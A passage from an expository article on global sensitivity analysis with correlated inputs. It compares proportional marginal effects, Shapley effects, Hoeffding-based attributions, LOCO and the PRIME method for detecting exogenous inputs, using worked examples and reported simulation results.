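This follows from the exclusion property and isn't specific to PME. A measure that gives X₁ and X₂ the same value in the first model and gives X₂ zero in the second has to jump, unless it gives both inputs almost nothing, as the total indices do. Coleman notes a related difference in regression, where LMG tends to equal shares as the correlations between regressors approach 1, while the PMVD shares depend on the data.

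The jump could mislead someone who wants to know which inputs carry information about the output. Foucault and colleagues also studied a COVID-19 model with nine uncertain parameters, several of them strongly correlated after calibration to French data. One parameter, the probability that an infected person has mild symptoms or none, accounted for 31.7% of the variance in total reported cases by Shapley effects and 88.4% by PME. The date when social distancing took effect accounted for 12.8% by Shapley effects and 0.5% by PME. Foucault and colleagues regard the PME division as better, but nobody has an independent correct answer for this model. The comparison mainly shows how much the ranking depends on the rule for sharing correlated contributions.

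Herin and colleagues describe the ranking from PME as more pronounced and in accordance with the model, though they warn that their tests were limited. With three or more inputs, a large share doesn't necessarily come from a large coefficient. Let X₂ and X₃ be independent standard normal inputs, let X₁ be (X₂ + X₃)/√2 plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and let

Y = X₁ + 10X₂ + 10X₃.

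Applying the recursion to the total indices of all seven groups gives X₁ 96.6% of the variance, and X₂ and X₃ 1.7% each. X₁ has the smallest coefficient, but it predicts the output almost perfectly by itself. We can therefore drop X₂ and X₃ together with little loss of accuracy, and the PME treat them as a nearly exogenous pair. The Shapley effects are about 50% for X₁ and 25% each for X₂ and X₃. An engineer who used the PME to decide which input to adjust would wrongly pick X₁, since moving X₂ by one unit with the others fixed changes the output ten times as much.

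PME also lack additivity, the only one of the four Shapley axioms they don't satisfy. For a program with several outputs, an analyst can add up an input's Shapley shares of each output's variance to get its share of the total variance. With PME, the analyst has to calculate the share of the total separately, and it may differ from the sum.

### Is the value function more important than the allocation?

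Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend choosing an attribution in three steps. The analyst picks a quantity to explain, then a value function that equals this quantity for the full group of inputs, and finally an allocation. They argue that the choice of value function matters most, because the allocation only summarises that function's 2^d values in d numbers.

PME look like a counterexample because they use the same information as the Shapley effects but give exogenous inputs zero. Il Idrissi and colleagues themselves cite PME as an example of an allocation designed for a purpose.

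However, the proportional value can only do this because the total indices already show that X₂ is exogenous. Marginal SHAP's value function doesn't always show it. In the program x₁·x₂ from the previous section, X₁ determines the output on every possible input, but at (1, 1) the value of X₁ alone is 0.5 instead of 1 because the average includes impossible records. An allocation based on such values can't rule out that the other half is due to X₂. So Il Idrissi and colleagues are right that an allocation can't repair a poor value function, but a good value function still needs an allocation that uses the information in it.

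PME also work only for global attribution. The proportional value requires non-negative values. Variances are never negative, but an input can push a single prediction below the average output, which gives a negative value. For local attributions, Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest keeping the Shapley value and changing the value function.

Their suggestion uses the Hoeffding decomposition, which writes the model as a constant plus one component for each group of inputs:

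G(X) = G₀ + G₁(X₁) + G₂(X₂) + G₁₂(X₁, X₂) + …

Wassily Hoeffding introduced this decomposition in 1948 for independent inputs, where all the components are uncorrelated. According to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), Stone and Hooker later extended it to dependent inputs by requiring two components to be uncorrelated only if the inputs of one include all the inputs of the other. For example, G₁₂ must be uncorrelated with G₁ and G₂, but G₁ and G₂ may be correlated with each other. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) proves that the components are unique if the joint density is never too small compared with the density the same inputs would have if certain groups of them were independent.

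The new value of a group is the sum of the components that involve only its inputs. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) describes this as an oblique projection. The conditional average is an orthogonal projection, which finds the function of the known inputs that is closest to the output. When Y = X₁, the closest function of X₂ is rX₂, so the conditional average gives X₂ a nonzero value. The decomposition's only component is X₁, so the oblique projection gives X₂ zero.

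The same argument works for any exogenous group E, provided the decomposition is unique. If we can write the output without the inputs in E, we can also decompose it without them. Because the decomposition is unique, every component that involves an input in E is then zero, and the ordinary Shapley value gives these inputs zero credit in every prediction. In the height-for-age model, the credits are x₁ for height and −0.8x₂ for age, so this method also distinguishes the two models that Shapley effects do not.

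Il Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the approach with f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where the inputs are standard normal with correlation r. Conditional SHAP gives X₁

x₁ + x₁x₂/2 + (r/2)(x₁ + x₁² − x₂ − x₂² − 1).

They report that oblique projections reduce this to x₁ + x₁x₂/2, which no longer depends on r. This doesn't seem to satisfy the conditions of the decomposition. The average of x₁x₂ given x₁ is rx₁², so the product is correlated with functions of x₁, and part of it belongs in the single-input components. If we solve for the components, X₁ receives

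x₁ + x₁x₂/2 + r(x₁² − x₂²)/(2(1 + r²)) − r/2.

The correlation affects the credit for the interaction but not the credit for the linear terms. This doesn't change the result for exogenous inputs.

Turning these local credits into shares of variance is harder because the components of dependent inputs can be correlated. We could use each credit's covariance with the output, but this can be negative. For Y = X₁ − 0.5X₂ with a correlation of 0.8 between the inputs, the covariances give X₁ 133% of the variance and X₂ −33%, while PME give them 80% and 20%.

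The components are also hard to calculate when inputs are dependent. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* calls this an open problem, since closed formulas exist only for independent inputs. TreeHFD, a 2025 algorithm, estimates the components from a data sample using ensembles of decision trees.

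## When is there a single right answer about which inputs are exogenous?

PME give exogenous inputs zero on the assumption that one exogenous group is larger than every other. Without some assumption of this kind, there can be several correct answers about which inputs are exogenous. Cho and Joseph state theirs in terms of mean-sufficient sets. A set S of inputs is mean-sufficient if it predicts the expected output as well as the whole list of inputs does:

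E[Y|X_S] = E[Y|X] almost surely.

In a deterministic model, the inputs in a mean-sufficient set determine the output, so the inputs outside it form an exogenous group. A mean-sufficient set is minimal if dropping any of its inputs would make the prediction worse. Every list of inputs has at least one minimal mean-sufficient set, and Cho and Joseph assume it has only one. The inputs in that set are then influential, and we can remove all the others, one at a time or together. If there are two minimal sets, some inputs belong to only one of them, and there is no simple answer to whether the model needs those inputs.

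### Inputs that can replace each other

Perfect correlation is the simplest way for the assumption to fail. In the earlier model Y = X₁ + X₂ with a correlation of 1, each input has a total Sobol index of 0, but the pair has a total index of 1. Each input alone is a minimal mean-sufficient set. Deleting every input with a total index of 0 would remove both and leave no inputs for predicting Y.

The analyst could delete one input and recompute the other's index, but the result depends on which input they delete first. Cho and Joseph point out that deletion also affects PME. PME gives two identical inputs half of the variance each, but if we delete one beforehand, the other receives all of it.

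Herin and colleagues exclude identical inputs by assuming that no input is a deterministic transformation of the others. This isn't enough to make the answer unique. Suppose that a pump is off (B = 0) or on (B = 1) with equal probability, and that two sensors give the readings

X₁ = B + U₁ and X₂ = B + U₂,

where the errors U₁ and U₂ are independent of each other and of B, and uniform between 0 and 0.5. The output is the state of the pump, Y = B.

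A reading is at most 0.5 when the pump is off and at least 1 when it is on, so we can tell the pump's state from either sensor alone. But neither reading determines the other. If X₁ is 0.2, we know only that X₂ is between 0 and 0.5. So Herin and colleagues' assumption holds, yet there are two minimal mean-sufficient sets, {X₁} and {X₂}.

Both total indices are zero, and the pair has a total index of 1. To calculate the PME, we replace the two zeros with the same small number ε, which gives each input a share of ε/(ε + ε) = 1/2. The theorem about PME doesn't apply, because the two exogenous groups have one input each, so neither is the largest. We get the same shares whether the program reads only X₁, reads only X₂ or averages the two before deciding. We can therefore see from the shares that there is a tie, but not which sensor the program reads.

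A tie can also be lopsided. Let B and C be independent coin flips, scored 0 or 1, and let Y = B + C be the number of heads. The inputs are

X₁ = B + C + U₁, X₂ = B + U₂ and X₃ = C + U₃,

with the same kind of errors as before. We can find Y by rounding X₁ down, or by rounding X₂ and X₃ down and adding the results. The minimal sets are therefore {X₁} and {X₂, X₃}. The largest exogenous group is {X₂, X₃}, so this time the theorem does apply, and PME give 100% of the variance to X₁. They do so even if the program adds up the rounded values of X₂ and X₃ and never reads X₁. The Shapley effects are 50%, 25% and 25%.

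Cho and Joseph rule this case out by assuming that the largest exogenous group contains every other exogenous group. Here, {X₂, X₃} doesn't contain {X₁}.

An analyst can look for such ties by calculating total indices for groups. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, suggest starting with one input, adding the input most strongly correlated with it, and continuing until the group contains all the inputs, calculating the group's importance at each step. In the pump example, this importance would jump from 0 to 1 at the second step, showing that the two zeros came from redundancy.

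### The condition that restores uniqueness

Let Z stand for all the inputs other than X₁ and X₂. Statisticians say that a distribution has the intersection property if the following always holds:

- if Y is independent of X₁ once we know X₂ and Z,
- and Y is independent of X₂ once we know X₁ and Z,
- then Y is independent of X₁ and X₂ together once we know Z.

The same must hold when X₁ and X₂ are groups of inputs. For a deterministic model, the property means that merging two exogenous groups always gives another exogenous group. We can then merge all the exogenous groups into one, and the remaining inputs are the unique minimal set. Every input with a total index of zero is in the merged group, so we can safely delete all such inputs at once.

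According to *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015), a joint density that is positive everywhere guarantees the intersection property. We can see why when Y = f(X₁, Z) and also Y = g(X₂, Z). With Z fixed, changing either X₁ or X₂ alone leaves Y unchanged, because g doesn't involve X₁ and f doesn't involve X₂. If every combination of values can occur, we can get from any pair (X₁, X₂) to any other by changing one input at a time, so Y depends only on Z.

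The argument still works when some combinations are impossible, as long as we can get from any possible combination to any other by changing one input at a time, without passing through an impossible one. For example, when X₂ equals X₁ plus bounded noise, the possible combinations form a diagonal band, and we can move along it in small steps. In the pump example, they form two separate squares, and changing only one reading can't take us from the square where both are below 0.5 to the square where both are at least 1.

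*On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) proves that, for continuous densities, this kind of connection is also necessary for the property to hold for every possible outcome variable. For discrete inputs, *Generating Graphoids from Generalised Conditional Probability* (2013) describes the condition in terms of chess. If we mark the possible combinations of input values on a board, a rook must be able to travel between any two marked squares while stopping only on marked ones.

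A particular output can have a unique minimal set even when the property fails. If the program in the pump example returned the reading X₁ instead of the pump's state, X₂ could not replace X₁, and the only minimal set would be {X₁}.

*Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* calls the sufficient conditions mild and says most distributions in practice should satisfy them. That seems plausible for quantities that vary smoothly, such as height and age, but less plausible when several inputs each reveal the same category, such as whether a machine is running.

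A distribution can also satisfy the condition by a very small margin. Suppose the sensor errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.15, and a program returns 1 if X₁ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The joint density is now positive everywhere, so X₁ is influential, X₂ is exogenous and there is no tie. But X₂ still predicts the output correctly almost every time, and the total index of X₁ is only about 0.3%. That small index is enough for PME to assign all of the variance to X₁.

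### Markov boundaries

The Markov boundary is a similar concept used in selecting variables for prediction. It is a minimal set of variables such that conditioning on them makes the outcome independent of the rest. It is unique if the intersection property holds.

For a deterministic model, the Markov boundary and the minimal mean-sufficient set are the same. They can differ when the outcome is noisy, because an input may affect the size of the noise without affecting the average. If Y = X₁ + X₂ε, where X₁, X₂ and ε are independent and ε has mean zero, then X₁ alone is mean-sufficient. The Markov boundary also contains X₂, because X₂ affects how far Y is likely to be from X₁.

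Even when the set is unique, it can be hard to find. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) notes that the correctness proof for IAMB, an algorithm that searches for Markov boundaries, needs a further condition called composition: if two variables are each uninformative about the outcome, given what we already know, they are also uninformative together. Two fair coins violate this condition if the outcome is whether they land differently. Neither coin is informative by itself, so a search that adds one informative variable at a time would add neither.

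### The list of inputs

Whether a set is mean-sufficient depends on which inputs are listed. Suppose Y = X₁, and X₂ is a proxy whose correlation with X₁ is 0.9. If both inputs are listed, X₂ is exogenous. If only X₂ is listed, the best available prediction is 0.9X₂, which explains 81% of the variance, and the remaining 19% looks like noise. The minimal set is then {X₂}, and the PME of X₂ rises from 0 to 100% of the explained variance.

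No analysis of the recorded data could correct this. If the inputs are jointly normal, X₂ and Y have the same joint distribution as they would if some process had produced Y by multiplying X₂ by 0.9 and adding independent noise.

With several proxies, the analyst may need all of them. Suppose X₂ and X₃ are both measurements of a standard normal X₁, with independent normal errors of variance 0.25. Both are exogenous to Y = X₁ if X₁ is on the list of inputs. If X₁ is not on the list, one measurement explains 80% of the variance of Y and the two together explain 89%, because averaging them reduces the error. Neither is then redundant, and each has a total index of 0.1 as a share of the explained variance.

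An omission can also turn an exogenous input into a suppressor. In the earlier program that returns the weight of some flour, the bowl's weight and the scale reading are both exogenous. If nobody recorded the flour's weight, we need both to estimate it, although the bowl's weight is still uninformative by itself.

Adding an input can instead make another input exogenous. Suppose that outdoor temperature affects a heating bill only through the number of hours the boiler runs. Temperature helps to predict the bill if the boiler's hours are not among the inputs, but it becomes exogenous once they are added.

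Omitted inputs matter much more when explaining the process that produced the outcomes than when explaining a finished program. An analyst can list everything the program reads, but can rarely list everything the process depends on.

### The fitted model and the process behind the data

A model fitted to data may use inputs that the process behind the data ignores. Ridge regression, for example, chooses weights that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the squared weights. Suppose that the process is Y = X₁, that X₁ and X₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and that the penalty is 0.1. With unlimited data, ridge regression minimises

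E[(Y − w₁X₁ − w₂X₂)²] + 0.1(w₁² + w₂²).

The solution is w₁ = 0.725 and w₂ = 0.225. The correct weights, 1 and 0, would give no prediction error but a penalty of 0.1. Spreading the weight over both inputs lowers the penalty to 0.058 and adds an error of 0.015, so the total is smaller. X₂ is exogenous to the process but influential in the fitted model, even though the model's predictions are very accurate.

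| Measure for X₂ | Process, Y = X₁ | Fitted model, 0.725X₁ + 0.225X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP value | 0 | 0.225x₂ |
| Total Sobol index | 0 | 1.1% |
| PME | 0 | 8.8% |
| Shapley effect | 40.5% | 44.8% |

The marginal SHAP value of 0.225x₂ is correct for the fitted model. If we raise X₂ by 1 and leave X₁ alone, the prediction rises by 0.225. But it would be wrong as a finding about the process, because the actual outcome wouldn't change. PME have the same limitation, since they give X₂ a positive share because the model we applied them to uses it.

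The opposite mistake is also possible. In the gene-expression experiment of Chen and colleagues, any relevant gene that the Lasso had dropped got a SHAP value of zero, which was correct for the Lasso, but it would be wrong to infer that the gene was irrelevant to the drug response.

Verdinelli and Wasserman distinguish "population" importance, which concerns the process that generates the data, from "algorithmic" importance, which concerns a particular fitted model. They also found that random forests, which average many decision trees, can distort the process in a similar way to ridge regression. Their simulated outcome was

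Y = 5W − 2(Z₁ + … + Z₂₀) + noise,

where every pair of inputs had the same correlation. The true slope for W is 5 whatever that correlation is. The slope in the fitted forest became flatter as they raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.9, and they found the same problem in three software packages. Fitting a linear regression first, and then a forest to its residuals, largely solved it. An analyst interested in the process therefore has to check the fitting method as well as the attribution method.

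### How correlation distorts importance

Verdinelli and Wasserman studied how correlation affects Shapley values and LOCO (leave out covariates). LOCO is the increase in mean squared error when we drop an input and predict the outcome as well as possible from the rest. Cho and Joseph note that it equals the total Sobol index before division by the variance.

Verdinelli and Wasserman compared the two measures in four linear examples with d inputs of variance 1. The outcome depends either on X₁ alone, with coefficient β, or on all the other inputs, each with coefficient γ. The inputs are either independent or identical.

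| Outcome depends on | Inputs | LOCO for X₁ | Shapley value for X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | Independent | β² | β² |
| X₁ only | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| All inputs except X₁ | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| All inputs except X₁ | Identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

With ten identical inputs and coefficients of 1, X₁ has a Shapley value of 0.1 when it is the only input in the formula and 8.1 when it is the only one missing from it. (Their paper prints γ²d² for the second case, but the value should be γ²(d − 1)²/d, because the d identical inputs share the outcome's explained variance, γ²(d − 1)², equally.)

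These extreme cases partly reflect the lack of a unique answer, since βX₁ and βX₂ are the same outcome when the inputs are identical. The comparison is fairer when the correlation is below 1. Then, for Y = X₁, LOCO understates how much X₁ matters but assigns zero to the unused X₂, whereas the Shapley value assigns importance to both.

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose that a good measure should

- be zero if and only if the expected outcome is not a function of the input,
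- not depend on the correlation between the input and the others,
- equal the squared coefficient in a linear model.

The Shapley value fails the first two requirements, and LOCO generally fails the second. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) does not accept the list, arguing that whether a measure should ignore correlation depends on what one wants importance to capture.

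### Decorrelated importance and its limits

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, proposed asking what LOCO would be if the input were independent of the others. Let x be the input of interest, z the remaining inputs and μ(x, z) the expected outcome. Their decorrelated LOCO is

ψ₀ = ∫∫ (μ(x, z) − μ₀(z))² p(x) p(z) dx dz, where μ₀(z) = ∫ μ(x, z) p(x) dx.

The formula keeps the marginal distributions of x and z but treats the two as independent. For Y = X₁ with standard normal inputs, it gives X₁ a value of 1 and X₂ a value of 0 at every correlation below 1. At a correlation of exactly 1, the confidence interval for the importance is infinitely wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider this appropriate, and it seems a better answer than zero or an equal share, because the two inputs are then identical in the data.

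Outside linear models, the measure, like marginal SHAP, relies on predictions for input combinations that rarely or never occur. In the pump example, half of the combinations in the integral pair a reading from a running pump with one from a stopped pump. If the fitted model uses only X₁, the measure assigns the whole output variance, 0.25, to X₁ and zero to X₂. If the model uses only X₂, the values are reversed. Both models fit the data perfectly, and an analyst who sees one result cannot tell from it that the other was possible.

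The measure is also hard to estimate. Verdinelli and Wasserman tested it on four nonlinear examples with 10,000 observations each, using linear models, additive models and random forests. Over 100 simulations, the confidence intervals contained the true value between 0% and 88% of the time, depending on the example and the fitting method. One can correct the bias in theory, but this requires estimates of the inputs' joint density, which are poor when the inputs are strongly correlated.

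Assuming a simpler form for μ, in which the effect of x is linear and its slope can vary linearly with z, gave better results. With additive models, the intervals then contained the true value at least 85% of the time. But when linear regression was used to estimate the remaining functions, the intervals missed the true value in every simulation of one example.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) conclude that removing the effect of correlation creates other biases, and they recommend a normalised LOCO instead. It divides an input's LOCO by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs can't predict. For Y = X₁, with a correlation of 0.9 between X₁ and X₂, the LOCO and unpredictable variance of X₁ are both 0.19, so its normalised LOCO is 1, while X₂'s is 0. In any linear model without perfect correlation, an input's normalised LOCO is its squared coefficient, and the calculation uses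 only combinations of input values that occur.

Normalising doesn't help with the two pump sensors. Each has a LOCO of zero because the other reveals the pump's state, and each has a positive unpredictable variance because of its own error. Both therefore have a normalised importance of zero, although removing both would leave the output completely unexplained.

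## Can exogenous inputs be detected in limited, noisy data?

Exogenous inputs can be detected in limited, noisy data only up to a point. An exogenous input has a total Sobol index of exactly zero, but an estimate of that index from recorded data almost never equals zero. The analyst has to decide how small an estimate must be to treat the input as exogenous, and this decision can be wrong. Detection is easier with a deterministic program that the analyst can run as often as necessary.

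### Running the program again

The standard method for such a program is the double Monte Carlo estimator. To estimate an input's total index, we

1. draw values for all the other inputs,
2. draw two or more values for this input from its distribution given those values, and run the program with each,
3. calculate the variance of the outputs,
4. repeat this many times, average the variances and divide by the output's overall variance.

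With two runs in the second step, the variance is half the squared difference between the two outputs. In *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, Huang and Joseph (2024) note that the average of these variances is an unbiased estimate and cite earlier advice that three runs are enough.

If the input is exogenous, the runs in each set give the same output and the estimate is zero, apart from rounding error. If two such runs differ by more than rounding error, on input combinations that can occur, that is good evidence that the input is influential. An estimate of zero is less conclusive. If only one pair of runs in a thousand would reveal a difference, a sample of 2,000 pairs would miss it 14% of the time.

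The second step is the difficult one because the analyst must know how each input varies given the others. For PME and Shapley effects, the analyst must know this for every group of inputs. Herin and colleagues used normal inputs in the Ishigami simulations, so the conditional distributions were easy to sample. They used 2,000 draws in the first step and 300 in the second, or 600,000 runs for each group. The four inputs form 14 groups whose indices need estimating, so one set of estimates takes about 8.4 million runs. That is feasible for a short formula but not for a simulation that takes an hour per run.

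### Using recorded data

When there is only a table of past inputs and outputs, the nearest neighbours of each record stand in for the repeated runs, as in the robot-arm example.

Huang and Joseph prefer to estimate the total index directly from the data rather than fit a predictive model first, because a poor model can distort the importance of its inputs and two equally accurate models can assign different importance to the same input. Their method, FIRST, selects inputs using nearest-neighbour estimates of the total index.

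As with the robot arm, differences between the neighbours bias the estimates. Suppose Y = X₁ and X₂ is an unused proxy. To estimate the total index of X₂, we compare records with similar values of X₁. If these values are spread evenly within 0.3 of a given record's value, the output has a variance of 0.3²/3 = 0.03 among the neighbours. With standard normal inputs, X₂ then appears to have a total index of 3%.

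This bias gets worse as the number of inputs grows. If 1,000 records are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, the typical distance to the nearest record is about 0.02 in two dimensions but more than 0.4 in ten.

Noise in the output adds a second error. Let Y = X₁ + ε, where X₁ has variance 1 and ε is independent noise with variance 0.1, and let the unused X₂ have correlation 0.9 with X₁. Even with unlimited data, the output has variance 0.1 once we know X₁. If we mistake this noise for the effect of X₂, the unnormalised total indices are 0.29 for X₁ and 0.1 for X₂. PME would give X₂ a share of 0.1/(0.29 + 0.1), or 26%, although the exact PME of X₂ is zero.

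Cho and Joseph show that if the noise averages zero whatever the inputs are, it adds the same amount to the unexplained variance of every group. It therefore cancels when we compare the unexplained variance with and without an input, so we don't need to estimate the noise and subtract it.

The estimates may not cancel exactly. Neighbours that must match on every input are further apart than neighbours that can differ on one, so the unexplained variance can seem to rise when we add an exogenous input, making the estimated total index negative. In one test, Cho and Joseph used 100 observations and included five unused inputs that were independent of everything else. The exact combined Shapley effect of those five is zero, but nearest-neighbour estimates gave −16%. Requiring that the estimated explained variance never fall when inputs are added to a group changed this to 9%.

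Negative estimates are worse for PME than for Shapley effects because the PME recursion adds up reciprocals. When some reciprocals are positive and others negative, their sum can be close to zero, which makes the shares very large.

### The cost of all the groups

PME require a value for each of the 2^d groups of inputs, but Shapley effects can take less computation. According to Lamboni, the direct algorithm for Shapley effects needs a number of runs proportional to d!(d − 1), which is about 33 million for ten inputs before multiplying by the sample sizes. Later algorithms reduced this to the order of 2^d, or used a random sample of the d! orders of arrival.

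Sampling random orders is less promising for PME, because a small fraction of the orders can have nearly all the weight. If five of ten inputs are exogenous, only the orders that begin with those five count. That is one order in 252, and the analyst doesn't know in advance which ones they are.

### How PRIME works

Cho and Joseph designed proportional inclusive marginal effects (PRIME) for noisy data. They first select the inputs that seem influential, then calculate PME for those and set the rest to zero. An input therefore gets an exact zero because the selection procedure excluded it, not because its PME was estimated to be zero.

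To better estimate the unexplained variance, PRIME first fits a linear regression to the outputs of each record's neighbours and uses the variance of the residuals. With 100 observations and a small group of inputs, it uses 15 neighbours. The regression removes the part of the bias that comes from the output's slope. For example, if the output is u + u² and the neighbours are spread evenly between −h and h, the variance of their outputs is h²/3 + 4h⁴/45. Subtracting the best straight line leaves 4h⁴/45. With h = 0.3, the bias falls from 0.031 to 0.0007.

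The selection then has three stages:

1. A ridge regression on all the inputs ranks them by the size of their coefficients. A standard criterion that penalises larger models (BIC) decides how many from the top of the list to start with.
2. Forward selection adds the input that most reduces the estimated unexplained variance, as long as the reduction exceeds a noise buffer. It repeats this until no remaining input passes.
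3. Backward elimination removes an input whose deletion raises the unexplained variance by no more than the buffer. It then recalculates everything before considering another.

Recalculating matters because two close substitutes may each look dispensable until one of them is gone.

The buffer is √(2 log m) times the standard error of the estimated change, where m is the number of inputs in the larger of the two groups, with a minimum of 2. When m is 5, the multiplier is about 1.8. The standard error comes from the usual formula for an average of independent numbers, but neighbouring records share data and so aren't independent. Cho and Joseph don't claim that the buffer gives a particular rate of false alarms.

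Finally, PRIME treats the variance that the selected inputs leave unexplained as noise and subtracts it from the estimates for smaller groups. It replaces negative results with zero, adjusts the values so that they never fall as a group grows, and calculates PME from them. If five of 20 inputs are selected, this last step involves 32 groups instead of about a million.

### What the theory guarantees

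Cho and Joseph prove that PRIME is consistent, meaning that its shares approach the exact PME as the number of observations grows. Besides a unique minimal mean-sufficient set, they assume that

- the starting set chosen by the ridge regression and BIC settles down,
- until every influential input has been added, the best one still missing reduces the unexplained variance by more than any exogenous input does, by a fixed margin,
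- deleting an influential input always costs at least a fixed amount,
- the number of selected inputs stays bounded,
- the estimates of unexplained variance are accurate for all groups of selected inputs at once.

They prove accuracy for any one fixed group, under conditions on the model's smoothness and the data's spread, but assume it for all groups together.

The second assumption can fail when a proxy summarises several influential inputs. Suppose that Y = X₁² + X₂², where X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal inputs, and that X₃ is a slightly inaccurate measurement of this sum. X₃ is exogenous, but it predicts the output far better than X₁ or X₂ alone. A linear regression would also favour X₃, because neither X₁ nor X₂ has a linear relationship with Y. Once X₃ is in the set, adding just one of the others barely improves the prediction. The search could stop there and give all the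 importance to the exogenous input.

Exogenous inputs may also be kept, even in theory. The theoretical guarantee is only that the influential inputs are kept with a probability approaching 1 and that any exogenous inputs kept with them receive shares approaching zero.

### How well PRIME performed

The main simulation used the Friedman function,

Y = 10 sin(πX₁X₂) + 20(X₃ − ½)² + 10X₄ + 5X₅ + ε,

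with standard normal noise, which makes up about 4% of the output variance. Cho and Joseph added five unused inputs, each a proxy for one of the five influential ones. The inputs were uniform between 0 and 1, and they set the correlation of each pair on a normal scale before converting to uniform values.

They compared PRIME with the noise-adjusted PME in the R package sensitivity. Their error measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and exact shares, relative to the exact total. An error of 0.1 means that roughly 10% of the importance went to the wrong inputs. With a correlation of 0.9, the mean errors over 30 datasets were:

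| Observations | PRIME | PRIME without selection | Noise-adjusted PME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.103 | 0.134 | 0.748 |
| 200 | 0.083 | 0.109 | 0.773 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.843 |

PRIME also had the lower error at correlations of 0 and 0.5. Leaving out the selection made only a modest difference, so most of its advantage came from the better estimates. The noise-adjusted PME didn't improve with more data, and with 100 observations its individual shares ranged from −2.6 to 3.8. Without the noise adjustment, the same software gave every input, including the proxies, a share of at least 3% in every dataset.

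This makes noise-adjusted PME a fairly weak baseline. A simpler estimator that used two neighbours but applied PRIME's constraints on the values did much better. With 200 observations and a correlation of 0.5, its error was 0.168, compared with 0.398 for noise-adjusted PME and 0.062 for PRIME.

Cho and Joseph also tested FIRST-SHAP, which selects inputs with FIRST and then calculates their Shapley effects. It often kept the proxies for X₁ and X₂ by mistake. Mean absolute SHAP values from a fitted ensemble of decision trees also assigned importance to the proxies.

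A mistaken selection distorts Shapley effects more than PME. Cho and Joseph applied both rules to the same estimates for all ten inputs, with 100 observations and a correlation of 0.9. The five proxies together received 39% under the Shapley rule and 2% under PME. With 500 observations, the shares were 38% and 1%. More data barely lowered the Shapley share because its exact value is 37%.

The opposite mistake, discarding an influential input, was common in harder tests. Cho and Joseph tested two other functions with lists of 20 inputs that included close proxies, and PRIME kept all the influential inputs in 76% of runs. On three engineering test functions with six to eight influential inputs each, neither PRIME nor any of the five competing methods ever kept them all, even with 500 observations. PRIME's shares were still accurate because the inputs it missed had small effects. This may not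 matter to someone who only wants a ranking, but a zero from PRIME doesn't show that an input is exogenous.

Suppressors were especially easy to miss. In one suppressor test with 100 observations, a search that started with no inputs found all the influential ones in 4% of runs. Starting with the ridge regression and BIC raised this to 72%. However, the same start lowered the success rate from 90% to 77% on the Friedman function with 100 inputs, which has no suppressors.

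### The concrete data

Cho and Joseph also analysed 1,030 concrete mixtures from the public UCI dataset repository. The output is compressive strength, and the inputs are the concrete's age and seven measures of its composition. They replaced the amount of water with the water-to-binder ratio, which engineers know to be important for strength. They then applied each method to 100 random subsets of 824 mixtures each.

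PRIME ranked the water-to-binder ratio and age as the two most important inputs, followed by cement. Noise-adjusted PME ranked age first and cement second, and usually gave the ratio little importance. All 100 sets of shares it produced contained negative values. FIRST-SHAP gave a plausible ranking, except that it placed fly ash above cement, which Cho and Joseph considered suspicious. Mean absolute SHAP had the same top three inputs as PRIME but assigned some importance to every other input.

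Nobody knows the exact shares for these data, so agreement with engineering knowledge is the main evidence in PRIME's favour. Its estimates also varied more than the spread across subsets suggests. The ratio's median share was 45.5%, and half of the subsets gave between 43.8% and 47.8%, but the share was 38.5% on all 1,030 mixtures. This gap is surprising because each subset contains 80% of the full data.

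In a separate check, PRIME typically kept five of the eight inputs. A nearest-neighbour predictor that used only the selected inputs had a typical error 13% lower on new data than one that used all eight. This suggests that the selection can improve nearest-neighbour prediction, though dropping a weakly influential input could have the same effect.

All of these tests come from the people who invented the method. PRIME also works only for continuous outputs, so it can't be used for classification, such as predicting whether a borrower will default.

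### Testing inputs one at a time

Statisticians have also developed tests of whether the output is independent of an input given all the other inputs. For a deterministic model, this independence means that the input is exogenous. If the output is noisy, it also means that the input doesn't affect the size of the noise.

Unlike PRIME, these tests aim for a stated error rate. Some limit the type I error, which is the probability of declaring a particular exogenous input influential. Others limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected proportion of exogenous inputs among all those declared influential. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, compare the main methods and add one of their own:

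| Method | Hypothesis tested | Error controlled | Knowledge of the inputs required |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | Dropping the input doesn't worsen the best prediction | Type I, in large samples and after a correction | None, but it needs good predictive models with and without the input |
| Conditional permutation | Output independent of the input given the others | Type I, in large samples and after a correction | An estimate of how the input varies given the others |
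| Conditional randomisation | The same | Type I, in samples of any size | The exact distribution of the input given the others |
| Knockoffs | The same, for every input | FDR, in samples of any size | The joint distribution of all the inputs |
| Semi-knockoffs | The same | Type I or FDR, in samples of any size | The average of the input given the others, with and without the output |

LOCO measures how much a model's error rises when we refit it without the input. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) points out that an ordinary t-test on this difference doesn't work. If the input is exogenous, the best predictions with and without it are identical, so with perfect models the difference would be zero for every record and the test would have no variance to use. In practice, the difference comes from fitting errors and doesn't follow the normal distribution that the t-test relies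 on. The usual corrections are to refit on separate data or to inflate the estimated variance. According to Reyero Lobo and colleagues, refitting on separate data makes influential inputs much harder to detect.

Conditional permutation importance avoids refitting the main model. Like the restricted shuffle of Borgonovo and colleagues, it shuffles only the part of an input that the other inputs don't predict. It shares LOCO's problem with vanishing variance but is less sensitive to poor estimates. Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain that either an accurate model or an accurate description of how the input varies is enough to recognise an exogenous input.

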